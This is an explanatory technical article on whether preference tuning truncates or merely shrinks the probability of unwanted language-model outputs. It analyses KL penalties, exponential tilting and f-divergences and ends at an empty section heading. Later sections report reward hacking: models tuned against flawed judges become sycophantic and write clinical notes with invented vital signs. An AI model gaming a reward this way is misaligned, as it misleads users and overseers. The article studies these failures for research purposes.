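# Does preference tuning truncate or merely shrink low-reward behaviours in language models?

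## What it means to truncate or to shrink a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that, given a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible reply. The answer a chatbot user sees is one random draw from that distribution. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, so the distribution covers much of what the text contains, including bad advice, buggy code and abuse. In a later stage, called preference tuning, they use people's judgements of which replies are better to make the preferred kind more likely and the rejected kind less likely. Rejected replies do become rarer, but it is harder to say whether their probability falls to zero or only to some small number. The difference matters because a popular model answers billions of prompts, and a reply with a one-in-a-million chance appears about a thousand times in every billion answers.

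### How a model produces a completion

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the network compresses the prompt, and whatever text it has generated so far, into a single vector of a few thousand numbers. It multiplies that vector with another vector belonging to each token in the vocabulary (an inner product), which yields one score per token. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

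pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the sampler draws a special end-of-text token. A completion is one full output for a given prompt.

Each token is drawn given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the probability of a completion is the product of these conditional probabilities. A completion of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Long completions are improbable even when the text is very predictable. Two hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a tiny probability for one string means little. The behaviours people object to are also rarely single strings, since an insult can be worded in countless ways. The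 probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the completions that show it, and that sum can be 0.3 even if every completion has a probability below one in a billion.

Operators can reshape the distribution during sampling by setting a temperature, T. The sampler divides every score by T before applying the softmax. If two tokens' scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring one is about 148 times as likely as the other at T = 1, about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.5, and about 12 times as likely at T = 2. A low temperature moves probability away from rare tokens, but they all keep some at any T above zero. At T = 0 the sampler always takes the top token, so the rare ones disappear from the output even though the network's scores have not changed. Operators may also add a cut-off. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023)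 describes how this sets the probabilities of all but a chosen subset of tokens to zero after the model has computed them. The observed rate of a behaviour therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

### The two routes of preference tuning

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes preference tuning as a middle stage of training. Developers first use instruction tuning, which trains the model token by token on example answers. After preference tuning, they often add a round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference tuning differs from instruction tuning in two ways that are relevant to rejected behaviour. Its feedback applies to whole responses, and it includes negative examples, so it also trains the model on what to avoid.

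The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators look at two completions of the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each completion a number, its reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

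P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The fraction depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. People choose A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 99.3% when it is 5, but no finite gap gives exactly 100%.

With the reward model in hand, developers sample completions from the language model, score them, and update the weights to raise the average reward minus a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning:

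average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over completions drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of the ratio of a completion's tuned probability to its reference probability. β sets the weight of the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

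Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed as a shortcut. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the place of a reward it uses β times the logarithm of the ratio between tuned and reference probability, puts that quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the weights so that the formula predicts the annotators' choices. For a pair with a preferred completion w and a rejected completion l, the loss is

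−log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

where π is the tuned model's probability, π_ref the reference model's, and σ the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Each update pushes the preferred completion up relative to the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

### Three completions, before and after

Suppose a user asks for help with a program that will not compile, and the model has only three possible completions. The numbers in this example are invented.

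| Completion | Before tuning | Shrunk | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient explanation | 0.60 | 0.900 | 0.90 |
| A curt pointer to the manual | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| An insult | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |

Shrinking a completion means lowering its probability but keeping it above zero, while truncating it means setting its probability to exactly zero. The model's support is the set of completions with probability above zero, so truncating the insult removes it from the support, but shrinking it does not. The probability left after shrinking is the residual probability, which is 0.001 for the insult in the middle column.

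The two tuned models are hard to tell apart by sampling their answers. A tester who draws 100 answers from the shrunk model has a 90% chance of seeing no insult. The models behave differently when something multiplies the odds of an insult. If a different wording of the prompt raised those odds a hundredfold, the shrunk model would insult the user about 9% of the time, while the truncated model still never would, because its odds start at zero.

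### Why a softmax never reaches zero

Softmax divides the exponential of a token's score by a finite sum of such exponentials. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) conclude in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a model with a softmax output can never fully rule out an unlikely word. A completion's probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is also positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) say the same of language models in *The Invisible Leash?*, on the condition that no tokens are masked out before sampling.

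As *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) points out, softmax gives a token zero probability only if its score is minus infinity. The scores are inner products of two finite vectors, so no finite setting of the weights can produce such a score, and neither can any finite number of finite training steps. If all scores lie within 30 of the top one and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, no token's probability is below roughly 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary preference tuning therefore shrinks the probability of a behaviour but cannot truncate it to zero.

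Standard language models use a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, but neural networks can use other output functions. Peters and colleagues built models with one that gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. When their best model for inflecting words had to form the past participle of "draw", it gave only three candidates any probability, including "drawn" and "drawed", and every other string of letters was outside the support.

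The one exception comes from computer rounding. According to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), the exponential in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, comes out as zero for inputs below about −103 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and below about −92 in the 16-bit format bf16. Software usually subtracts the top score from all the scores before taking exponentials. This keeps the results from being too large to represent, but they can still be too small. A token whose score is more than about 103 below the top one therefore gets a probability of exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Without rounding, its probability would have been around 10⁻⁴⁵ or less, which is far too small to matter in any deployment.

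Coarser number formats make zero probabilities more likely. *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some word probabilities of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became zero after conversion to low precision. The average loss then became infinite, because the loss contains the logarithm of the probability. Keeping the probabilities and the final losses in full precision fixed this, so the zeros were an engineering fault more than a way to remove behaviours.

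Rounding also affects training. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained until they were almost certain of the right answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score exceeds every other score by about 16, the computed loss and the gradient on that answer are both exactly zero. The wrong answers still have small positive probabilities at that point, so a loss of zero is not evidence of truncation.

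Finally, rounding could cut off the tail when a token is drawn. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) showed that samplers that add random noise to the scores cannot produce a noise value above about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, so they draw the rarest tokens less often than they should. The effect was large in masked diffusion models, which fill in a text over thousands of passes, and it made their output visibly repetitive. The same paper found no notable problem in ordinary token-by-token generation. *GRAFT* (2026) found that PyTorch's standard sampling routine drew rare tokens from an artificial distribution at 0.993 ± 0.011 of their proper rate over 400,000 draws. This is reassuring for moderately rare events, but 400,000 draws are too few to test events with a probability of one in a billion.

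### Three senses of "removed"

A behaviour can have positive probability and still never appear in practice. A network with random weights, which spreads its probability about evenly over 50,000 tokens, gives any particular text of 200 tokens a probability near 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, so the text is in the support even though nobody will ever see it. People who ask whether tuning removed a behaviour are usually asking something other than whether its probability is exactly zero, and they could mean at least three things.

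The question of whether tuning truncates or shrinks a behaviour may be about the training objective. Every objective has an ideal solution, the distribution that would score best if the network could represent any distribution. If the ideal solution gives a rejected completion zero probability, training keeps lowering that completion's probability for as long as it runs, though a softmax never reaches exactly zero. If the ideal solution gives it a positive probability, training that works as intended settles at that value, and longer training does not lower it further. The ideal solution for the KL-penalised objective multiplies each completion's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

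The question may also be whether the behaviour is now too rare to matter in use. The answer then depends on how often people use the model. If a behaviour has probability s in one answer, the chance of at least one occurrence in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 1/10,000, this is about 1% in a hundred answers, 63% in ten thousand and 99% in fifty thousand. Wu and colleagues use the formula to define empirical support, which in their experiments is the set of questions that a model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. The same idea applies to the set of completions that appear within a stated number of samples. A completion with probability far below 1/n will usually be missing from a set of n samples. Empirical support can therefore grow or shrink while exact support stays the same, and Wu and colleagues note that training can make a practically invisible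 completion observable in this way.

For unwanted behaviour, the corresponding s is the per-prompt harm probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) says that alignment work has made harmful outputs much less likely, but that common evaluations ignore the rare ones that remain.

The third possibility concerns the weights, which might still contain everything needed to produce a behaviour that the model almost never produces. Developers often want this. For example, Rafailov and colleagues describe a coding assistant that should represent common programming mistakes well enough to correct them, but should not make them in its own code. Researchers disagree about how much preference tuning changes what the weights contain. The LIMA paper of 2023 proposed that a model learns almost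 all its knowledge and capabilities in the first stage of training, and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use. In the web edition of the RLHF Book, Lambert rejects this as too strong, citing base models that learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He still holds that the base model determines most of what the final model can do, and that later training draws it out. Neither account gives a reason to expect a behaviour to leave the weights merely because it has become rare in the output.

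## What the KL penalty leaves of a low-reward completion

The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective determines how much probability a rejected completion keeps. To find it, take a single prompt and let q be any distribution over the prompt's completions. The objective gives q the value

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all completions y. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. The ideal solution is the q with the largest J.

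### Deriving the tilted distribution

The quickest derivation starts from the solution stated earlier and then shows that nothing beats it. In symbols, that solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Researchers call this reweighting of the reference model exponential tilting. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the tilted distribution:

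r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Now put this expression in place of r(y) in J. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so J has its unique maximum at q = π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that the proof needs only this non-negativity, not calculus. He also traces the exponential form, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered, to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007.

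Because of the logarithm in the penalty, π* gives a nonzero probability to every completion the reference model can produce. Apart from a constant, the gain in J per unit of probability added to a completion y is r(y) − β log[q(y)/π_ref(y)]. This gain grows without limit as q(y) approaches zero, so giving y a small enough probability raises J however low its reward is, as long as the reward is finite. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude from this, in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, that training only on successful completions produces a more concentrated model than the KL-penalised objective calls for.

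The formula for J also gives the loss from truncation. Suppose an unwanted behaviour has probability s under π*. Deleting it and scaling up everything else lowers J by β log(1/(1 − s)), which is close to βs when s is small. Shu and colleagues prove that any distribution avoiding those completions lowers J by at least this much. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) correctly argues that, under a KL penalty, any model with fewer bad outputs than the optimum has a lower return, but the difference can be tiny. With s = 0.00075, truncation lowers J by about 0.00075β. The objective does favour shrinking over truncating, but so slightly that a developer could remove the remainder by some other means with almost no reduction in J.

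### The reward as evidence

The tilting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the revised probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence under it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and the tilted model as the posterior. Maximising J is the same as minimising the KL divergence from q to this posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means fitting a distribution that one can sample from to one that is hard to compute directly.

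Korbak and colleagues present this Bayesian view as a justification for the penalty, whose purpose they thought was poorly understood. Without the penalty, the output would collapse onto the highest-scoring text even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With it, β sets how much weight the reward gets as evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces a modest update from the prior, while a very weak one amounts to taking the observation as close to absolute truth.

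In Bayesian terms, shrinking is like seeing evidence that is improbable under a hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis less likely, while truncating is like seeing evidence that is impossible under it, which rules it out. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never curse. Its designer can replace exp(r(y)/β) with a factor of 1 for clean text and 0 for text that contains a curse. The posterior then gives every cursing completion a probability of exactly zero and keeps the clean ones in their old proportions. A factor of zero requires a reward of minus infinity, but a reward network outputs finite numbers.

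The Bayesian reading also distinguishes between specifying the wrong target and training a network that misses the right one. The formulas below describe the target, which real training may not reach.

### How far the odds fall

The constant Z is a sum over every possible completion, so nobody can compute it for a real model. It disappears from comparisons, however, because both completions' probabilities contain it. For a good and a bad completion of the same prompt,

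odds of bad after tuning = odds of bad before tuning × exp(−gap/β)

where the odds are the bad completion's probability divided by the good one's, and the gap is the good completion's reward minus the bad one's. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, states the same formula for pairs of images.

How much tuning lowers a worse completion's odds relative to a better one depends only on the reward gap divided by β, so the same human judgements can lead to very different reductions. If annotators choose the better completion 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Tuning then divides the worse completion's odds by about 7 when β = 1 and by about 490 million when β = 0.1.

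For a whole behaviour, suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers to some prompt show it, so its odds start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that these answers all have the same reward and that the others all share a higher one.

| Reward gap | Factor on the odds | Odds after tuning | Expected cases in a billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5β | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 750,000 |
| 10β | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 5,000 |
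| 20β | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.2 |

Doubling the gap squares the factor, so the remainder quickly goes from something a modest test would find to something that may never occur.

In practice, bad answers do not all get the same score, and the highest-scoring ones make up most of what remains after tuning. If the starting probability of a bad answer is still 10%, but 99% of bad answers score 20β below the good ones and the other 1% score only 2β below, the odds of a bad answer after tuning are 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. That is more than half a million times the figure in the bottom row, and nearly all of it comes from the 1%. A tester who relies on the score of a typical bad answer will therefore underestimate the probability of a bad answer after tuning.

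### A floor and a ceiling

When rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, the tilting formula sets a limit on how far any completion can fall. Z is an average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's completions, so it cannot exceed exp(r_max/β). The numerator's factor cannot be smaller than exp(r_min/β). Dividing one by the other gives

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) × exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β)

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, states the bound for rewards between −B and B, a range of 2B. Because the bound holds for every completion, it also holds for the total probability of any behaviour. If an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1 and β is 0.1, no behaviour can fall below 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ times its reference probability. A behaviour that starts at 10% keeps a probability of at least 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, slightly less than the 5.0 × 10⁻⁶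 in the table's middle row. To lower the bound, a developer has to widen the range of rewards, reduce β or tune again from a new reference model.

The same argument also shows that no completion's probability can exceed its reference probability times exp((r_max − r_min)/β). A completion with a reference probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward. Shu and colleagues explain that the KL penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives such a completion a nonzero probability. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, likewise find that a method whose target is a tilted version of a frozen reference model can only keep or reweight the behaviours already in that model.

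A softmax model gives every completion a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit on how much tuning can raise a completion's probability matters more than the rule that zero-probability completions stay at zero. With a reward range of 10β, a completion that starts with a probability of one in a trillion can reach at most about two in a hundred million.

### Several rounds with a reset reference model

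Developers can tune a model more than once, and at the start of each round they can make the latest model the new reference. The second round then multiplies probabilities that already contain one factor of exp(r(y)/β) by another. After K rounds with the same reward,

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp(K r(y)/β)

where π_0 is the model before the first round. As Shu and colleagues prove, this is the distribution that a single round would reach with a penalty of β/K. In the example above, a behaviour that starts at 10% with a gap of 5β has odds of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ after one round, 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ after two and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ after four. The floor falls at the same pace, but it is positive after any finite number of rounds. If developers refit the reward model between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of the successive rewards, so a completion shrinks according to its total score across all of them.

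A series of resets and one round with a small β have the same ideal solution, but they can give different results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, so that its targets matched those of the resets. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. The paper attributes this to the reset penalty keeping the model close to the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, add that a penalty towards a fixed reference has to be weak for the model to approach the maximum reward, whereas resets allow a strong penalty in every round because the small steps add up.

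Resetting the reference removes any limit on the model's total distance from its starting point, and it multiplies the effect of the reward whether the reward is right or wrong. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) contrasts a fixed reference, which keeps the search near the original model, with an updated one, which lets the model move away step by step. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, study image generators and warn that a reference which follows the current model too closely can lead it to exploit flaws in the reward. They added a second KL penalty, tied to the original pre-trained model, to contain the drift.

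### Prompts on which all completions score alike

Exponential tilting depends on differences in reward between completions of the same prompt. If every completion of a prompt gets the same score, even a very low one, exp(r(y)/β) is the same for all of them and cancels against Z, so the tuned model equals the reference model on that prompt. Kang proves more generally that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

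If a reward model gives a correct drug dosage and a subtly wrong one the same score because both answers are clear and polite, the tuned model keeps the reference model's ratio of wrong to correct dosages. A reward gap of 0.1β lowers the probability of a behaviour only from 10% to 9.1%.

Disagreement among annotators can also keep reward gaps small. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard, 72% agreement would mean each annotator picked the better completion about 83% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of only 1.6. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and the gap for a blatant insult is surely larger, but developers have no reason to expect large gaps on every prompt where harm is possible.

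Tilting can also fail on a prompt when nearly all of the reference model's answers to it are bad. If 99.99% of them are harmful and the rare refusal scores 5β higher, 98.5% of the tuned model's answers are still harmful. A gap of 10β reduces this to 31%. The harmful answers persist even though the reward model scores every answer correctly, because good answers are so rare in the reference model. The average reward over many prompts can therefore be high while the answers to a few prompts of this kind remain almost unchanged.

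### A reward model that misjudges

If the reward model scores a harmful completion above a harmless one, tuning makes the harmful completion more common. Lowering β strengthens this effect, because the exponential that suppresses harmful completions correctly given low scores also amplifies those mistakenly given high ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that smaller KL penalties go with more reward hacking, in which completions score highly on the reward model without having the quality the score should measure.

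A small change to the earlier example shows how few reward-model errors it takes. As before, the numbers are invented and 10% of the reference model's answers are bad. The reward model scores the bad answers 1 point below the good ones, except for one bad answer in a million, which it scores 1 point above.

| β | Bad answers after tuning, no errors | Bad answers after tuning, one in a million overrated |
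|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.075% | 0.076% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.24% |
| 0.05 | 0.00000002% | 98% |

At β = 0.2 the error has almost no effect, and at β = 0.05 it dominates the model's output. The share of bad answers is lowest, at 0.022%, when β is about 0.145. A developer can make the floor derived earlier as low as they like by lowering β, but once the reward contains even rare errors, the lowest share of bad answers they can reach by changing β alone depends on how rare and how large the errors are.

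Such errors are hard to notice in advance. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that scores common outputs correctly and rare ones incorrectly. The judge's average error on the untuned model's outputs is small because those outputs seldom include the ones it misjudges. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad, with a true reward of −1, and the judge gives them +1 but correctly gives the good outputs 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.004, but tilting the model towards its scores with β = 0.1 makes about 96% of the outputs bad.

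Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions. A user said they believed a wrong answer, and a language model with fixed weights then chose between that answer and the correct one. Because there were only two possible outputs, they could compute the tilt exactly, so imperfect training could not affect the result. The untuned model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting it with β = 0.25 towards a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%.

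They then tried to repair the judge by replacing its scores with the true ones on a sample of answers. When they drew 256 answers from the untuned model, the error rate after tilting was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and gave little information about where the judge went wrong. They also drew answers from what they call the envelope, a distribution that starts from the model tuned against the flawed judge and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. Half of these answers were wrong, and using 256 of them to repair the judge reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

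A second experiment used actual DPO training. A small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' conversations with patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The scoring rules rewarded recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, so the judge overrated notes with invented ones. The researchers had another model revise the rules using eight labelled notes. When those eight came from the untuned model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after 128 updates, even though completeness scores improved. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, supplied the labels and the final quality ratings, so the experiment does not show how doctors would have rated the notes.

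Very large reward errors can defeat the KL penalty even when they concern extremely rare completions. Raising one completion's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred adds only about 0.22 to the KL divergence, because the penalty is an average over the tuned model's outputs and 99% of those keep nearly the same probabilities. The change improves the training objective if the completion scores more than about 22β above the rest. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses the extreme form, which Kwa and colleagues described in 2024 as catastrophic Goodhart. If very high scores are common enough, the measured reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small. Capping the reward prevents this by restoring the limit on how much any completion's probability can rise. But narrowing the range of rewards also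 raises the lower bound on the probability of completions that the reward model rightly scores as bad.

Some proposals change the target so that it depends less on doubtful scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) raises the reference probabilities to a power before tilting. A power above one lowers the weight of improbable completions, whatever their reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain. If a completion's reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the corrected reward is μ − σ²/(2c), where a smaller c means more caution. This correction removes much of a harmful completion's advantage if the reward model overrates it with wide uncertainty, but almost none if the model is nearly certain.

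## Training objectives that assign zero probability

A KL penalty leaves every completion some probability because of the logarithm in the KL divergence. With certain other penalties, the ideal solution gives exactly zero probability to any completion whose reward is low enough, even if that reward is finite. An objective with a KL penalty can also have a truncated solution if β goes to zero or the preference data imply an infinite reward gap.

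### Which penalties truncate

Most of the alternatives to KL are f-divergences. An f-divergence takes the ratio between each completion's new probability and its reference probability, applies a function f to it, and averages the results over the reference model's completions:

D_f(q ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(t), where t = q(y)/π_ref(y)

The function f is convex, so its slope never falls as t grows. It also satisfies f(1) = 0, so a completion whose probability stays the same adds nothing to the divergence. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives Pearson's chi-squared divergence.

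Suppose training maximises the average reward minus η × D_f, where η is the strength of the penalty. Adding a little probability to a completion y changes this objective at the rate r(y) − η f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. At the optimum, every completion with nonzero probability has the same rate, τ, because otherwise shifting probability from a completion with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. A completion stays at zero if its rate at t = 0 is no higher than τ.

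Whether that can happen depends on the slope of f near zero. If the slope stays finite as t goes to zero, a low enough reward brings the rate down to τ, and the completion gets exactly zero. If the slope goes to minus infinity, the rate goes to plus infinity, and no finite reward is low enough. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give the general solution:

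π*(y) = π_ref(y) × ψ((r(y) − τ)/η)

Here ψ(s) is zero if s is at or below the slope of f at zero. Otherwise ψ(s) is the ratio t at which the slope equals s. The constant τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. The result requires a strictly convex f and a reference model that gives every completion a nonzero probability. For KL, ψ is an exponential, and the formula reduces to exponential tilting. For Pearson's divergence it becomes

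π*(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, 1 + (r(y) − τ)/(2η))

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, list the slopes of several common choices.

| Penalty | Slope of f as t goes to zero | Ideal solution |
|---|---|---|
| KL(tuned ‖ reference), the usual choice | minus infinity | keeps every completion |
| KL(reference ‖ tuned) | minus infinity | keeps every completion |
| Jensen–Shannon | minus infinity | keeps every completion |
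| Chi-squared plus KL | minus infinity | keeps every completion |
| Chi-squared | −2 | can truncate |
| Total variation | −1/2 | can truncate |

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is not strictly convex, so the formula above does not cover it. Moving a unit of probability from one completion to another adds η to the penalty, however much has already moved. The optimum therefore moves all the probability from every completion that scores more than η below the best one to the best one. Other completions within η of the best keep their reference probability.

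KL lies on the border between penalties that can truncate and penalties that do not. The α-divergences are a family of f-divergences that includes half of Pearson's divergence at α = 2 and approaches KL as α goes to 1. In the solutions that Latham and Moharrami derive for this family, some completions can get zero probability if α is above 1, but none do if α is between 0 and 1. For α above 1, a completion gets zero probability only if its reward is at least η/(α − 1) below τ. This gap grows as α approaches 1 and is 100η at α = 1.01.

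Researchers in reinforcement learning knew the rule before anyone applied it to preference tuning. In *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2019) studied bonuses for spreading probability over many actions, which are roughly equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a uniform reference. They objected that a softmax solution leaves probability on terrible actions and so may be unsafe. They also proved that a finite slope is necessary for truncation but not sufficient, because a strong enough penalty leaves every action with some probability, however low its reward.

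### Two completions under two penalties

Suppose a prompt has only two completions, a good one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 1, and a bad one with reference probability 0.1 and reward 0. As long as neither completion's new probability is zero, τ under Pearson's penalty equals the reference model's average reward, 0.9. The bad completion's new probability is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.9/(2η)), which reaches zero at η = 0.45, leaving the good completion with all the probability. A KL penalty with β = 0.45 instead multiplies the bad completion's odds by exp(−1/0.45), or about 0.108, which leaves it a probability of about 1.2%.

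| Strength (η or β) | Bad completion under Pearson's penalty | Bad completion under KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.07% |

Comparing the two columns row by row means little, because η and β are on different scales. For small departures from the reference model, Pearson's divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so η = 0.45 is comparable to β = 0.9 in that range. For large departures, there is no fixed conversion. Regardless of scale, every η up to 0.45 removes the bad completion, while no positive β does.

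The cut-off also varies from prompt to prompt. If a share s of the reference model's answers is bad and they all score g below the good ones, Pearson's penalty removes them when the penalty strength η is at most g(1 − s)/2. With g = 1, the cut-off is 0.45 if 10% of the answers are bad, but 0.00005 if 99.99% are. At η = 0.45, the share of good answers in the second case rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%. A developer who sets one strength for all prompts may therefore remove a behaviour where it was already uncommon but barely reduce it where it was the norm.

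Good answers gain so little there because the multiplier grows linearly with the reward under Pearson's formula, rather than exponentially, as under KL. This slower growth also protects against a reward model that overrates a few bad answers. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates one bad answer in a million, no β brought the share of bad answers below 0.022%. Pearson's penalty at η = 0.45 removes the correctly scored bad answers and roughly doubles the probability of the overrated ones, so the total share of bad answers is 0.00002%. Even at η = 0.001 it is only 0.005%. But if η falls as low as 5 × 10⁻⁸, every good answer gets zero probability at the optimum and only the overrated bad answers remain.

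### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built a variant of DPO around the chi-squared divergence because of this resistance to reward errors. They argue that KL is too weak to stop a model from overfitting to an inaccurate reward. They also prove that their method needs preference data to cover only the answers of a good model, not those of every model that training might produce.

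Huang and colleagues add a KL term to the chi-squared penalty, so their method does not truncate. They need the term because DPO expresses a completion's reward in terms of the ratio of its tuned probability to its reference probability. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, that ratio is zero for every completion below the cut-off, however far below, so it no longer determines the reward. The combined penalty replaces β log t in the DPO loss with β(t + log t), where t is the ratio. The logarithm gives the penalty an infinitely steep slope at zero, so every completion keeps some probability.

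If rewards lie between 0 and R, and both penalties have strength β, the optimum multiplies a completion's reference probability by at least exp(−R/β) and at most 1 + R/β, up to constant factors. With the KL penalty alone, the minimum has the same form, but the maximum is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the maximum is about 11 with both penalties and about 22,000 with KL alone. Using both penalties therefore limits how much errors can raise a bad completion's probability, but completions that deserve a low score keep about the same guaranteed minimum as under KL alone.

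Huang and colleagues obtain the same guarantees with any positive fraction of the KL term. Li and colleagues had proved more generally that adding any amount of a non-truncating regulariser to a truncating one removes the truncation. But the weight of the KL term greatly affects how much probability remains. In the two-completion example with Pearson's penalty at η = 0.45, adding KL with β = 0.9 leaves the bad completion with probability 5.6%, and β = 0.009 leaves it with 0.3%. At η = 0.2 and β = 0.004, it keeps about 5 × 10⁻⁶². The completion is still in the support, but a single token with that probability would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

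### Pass/fail filters and small β

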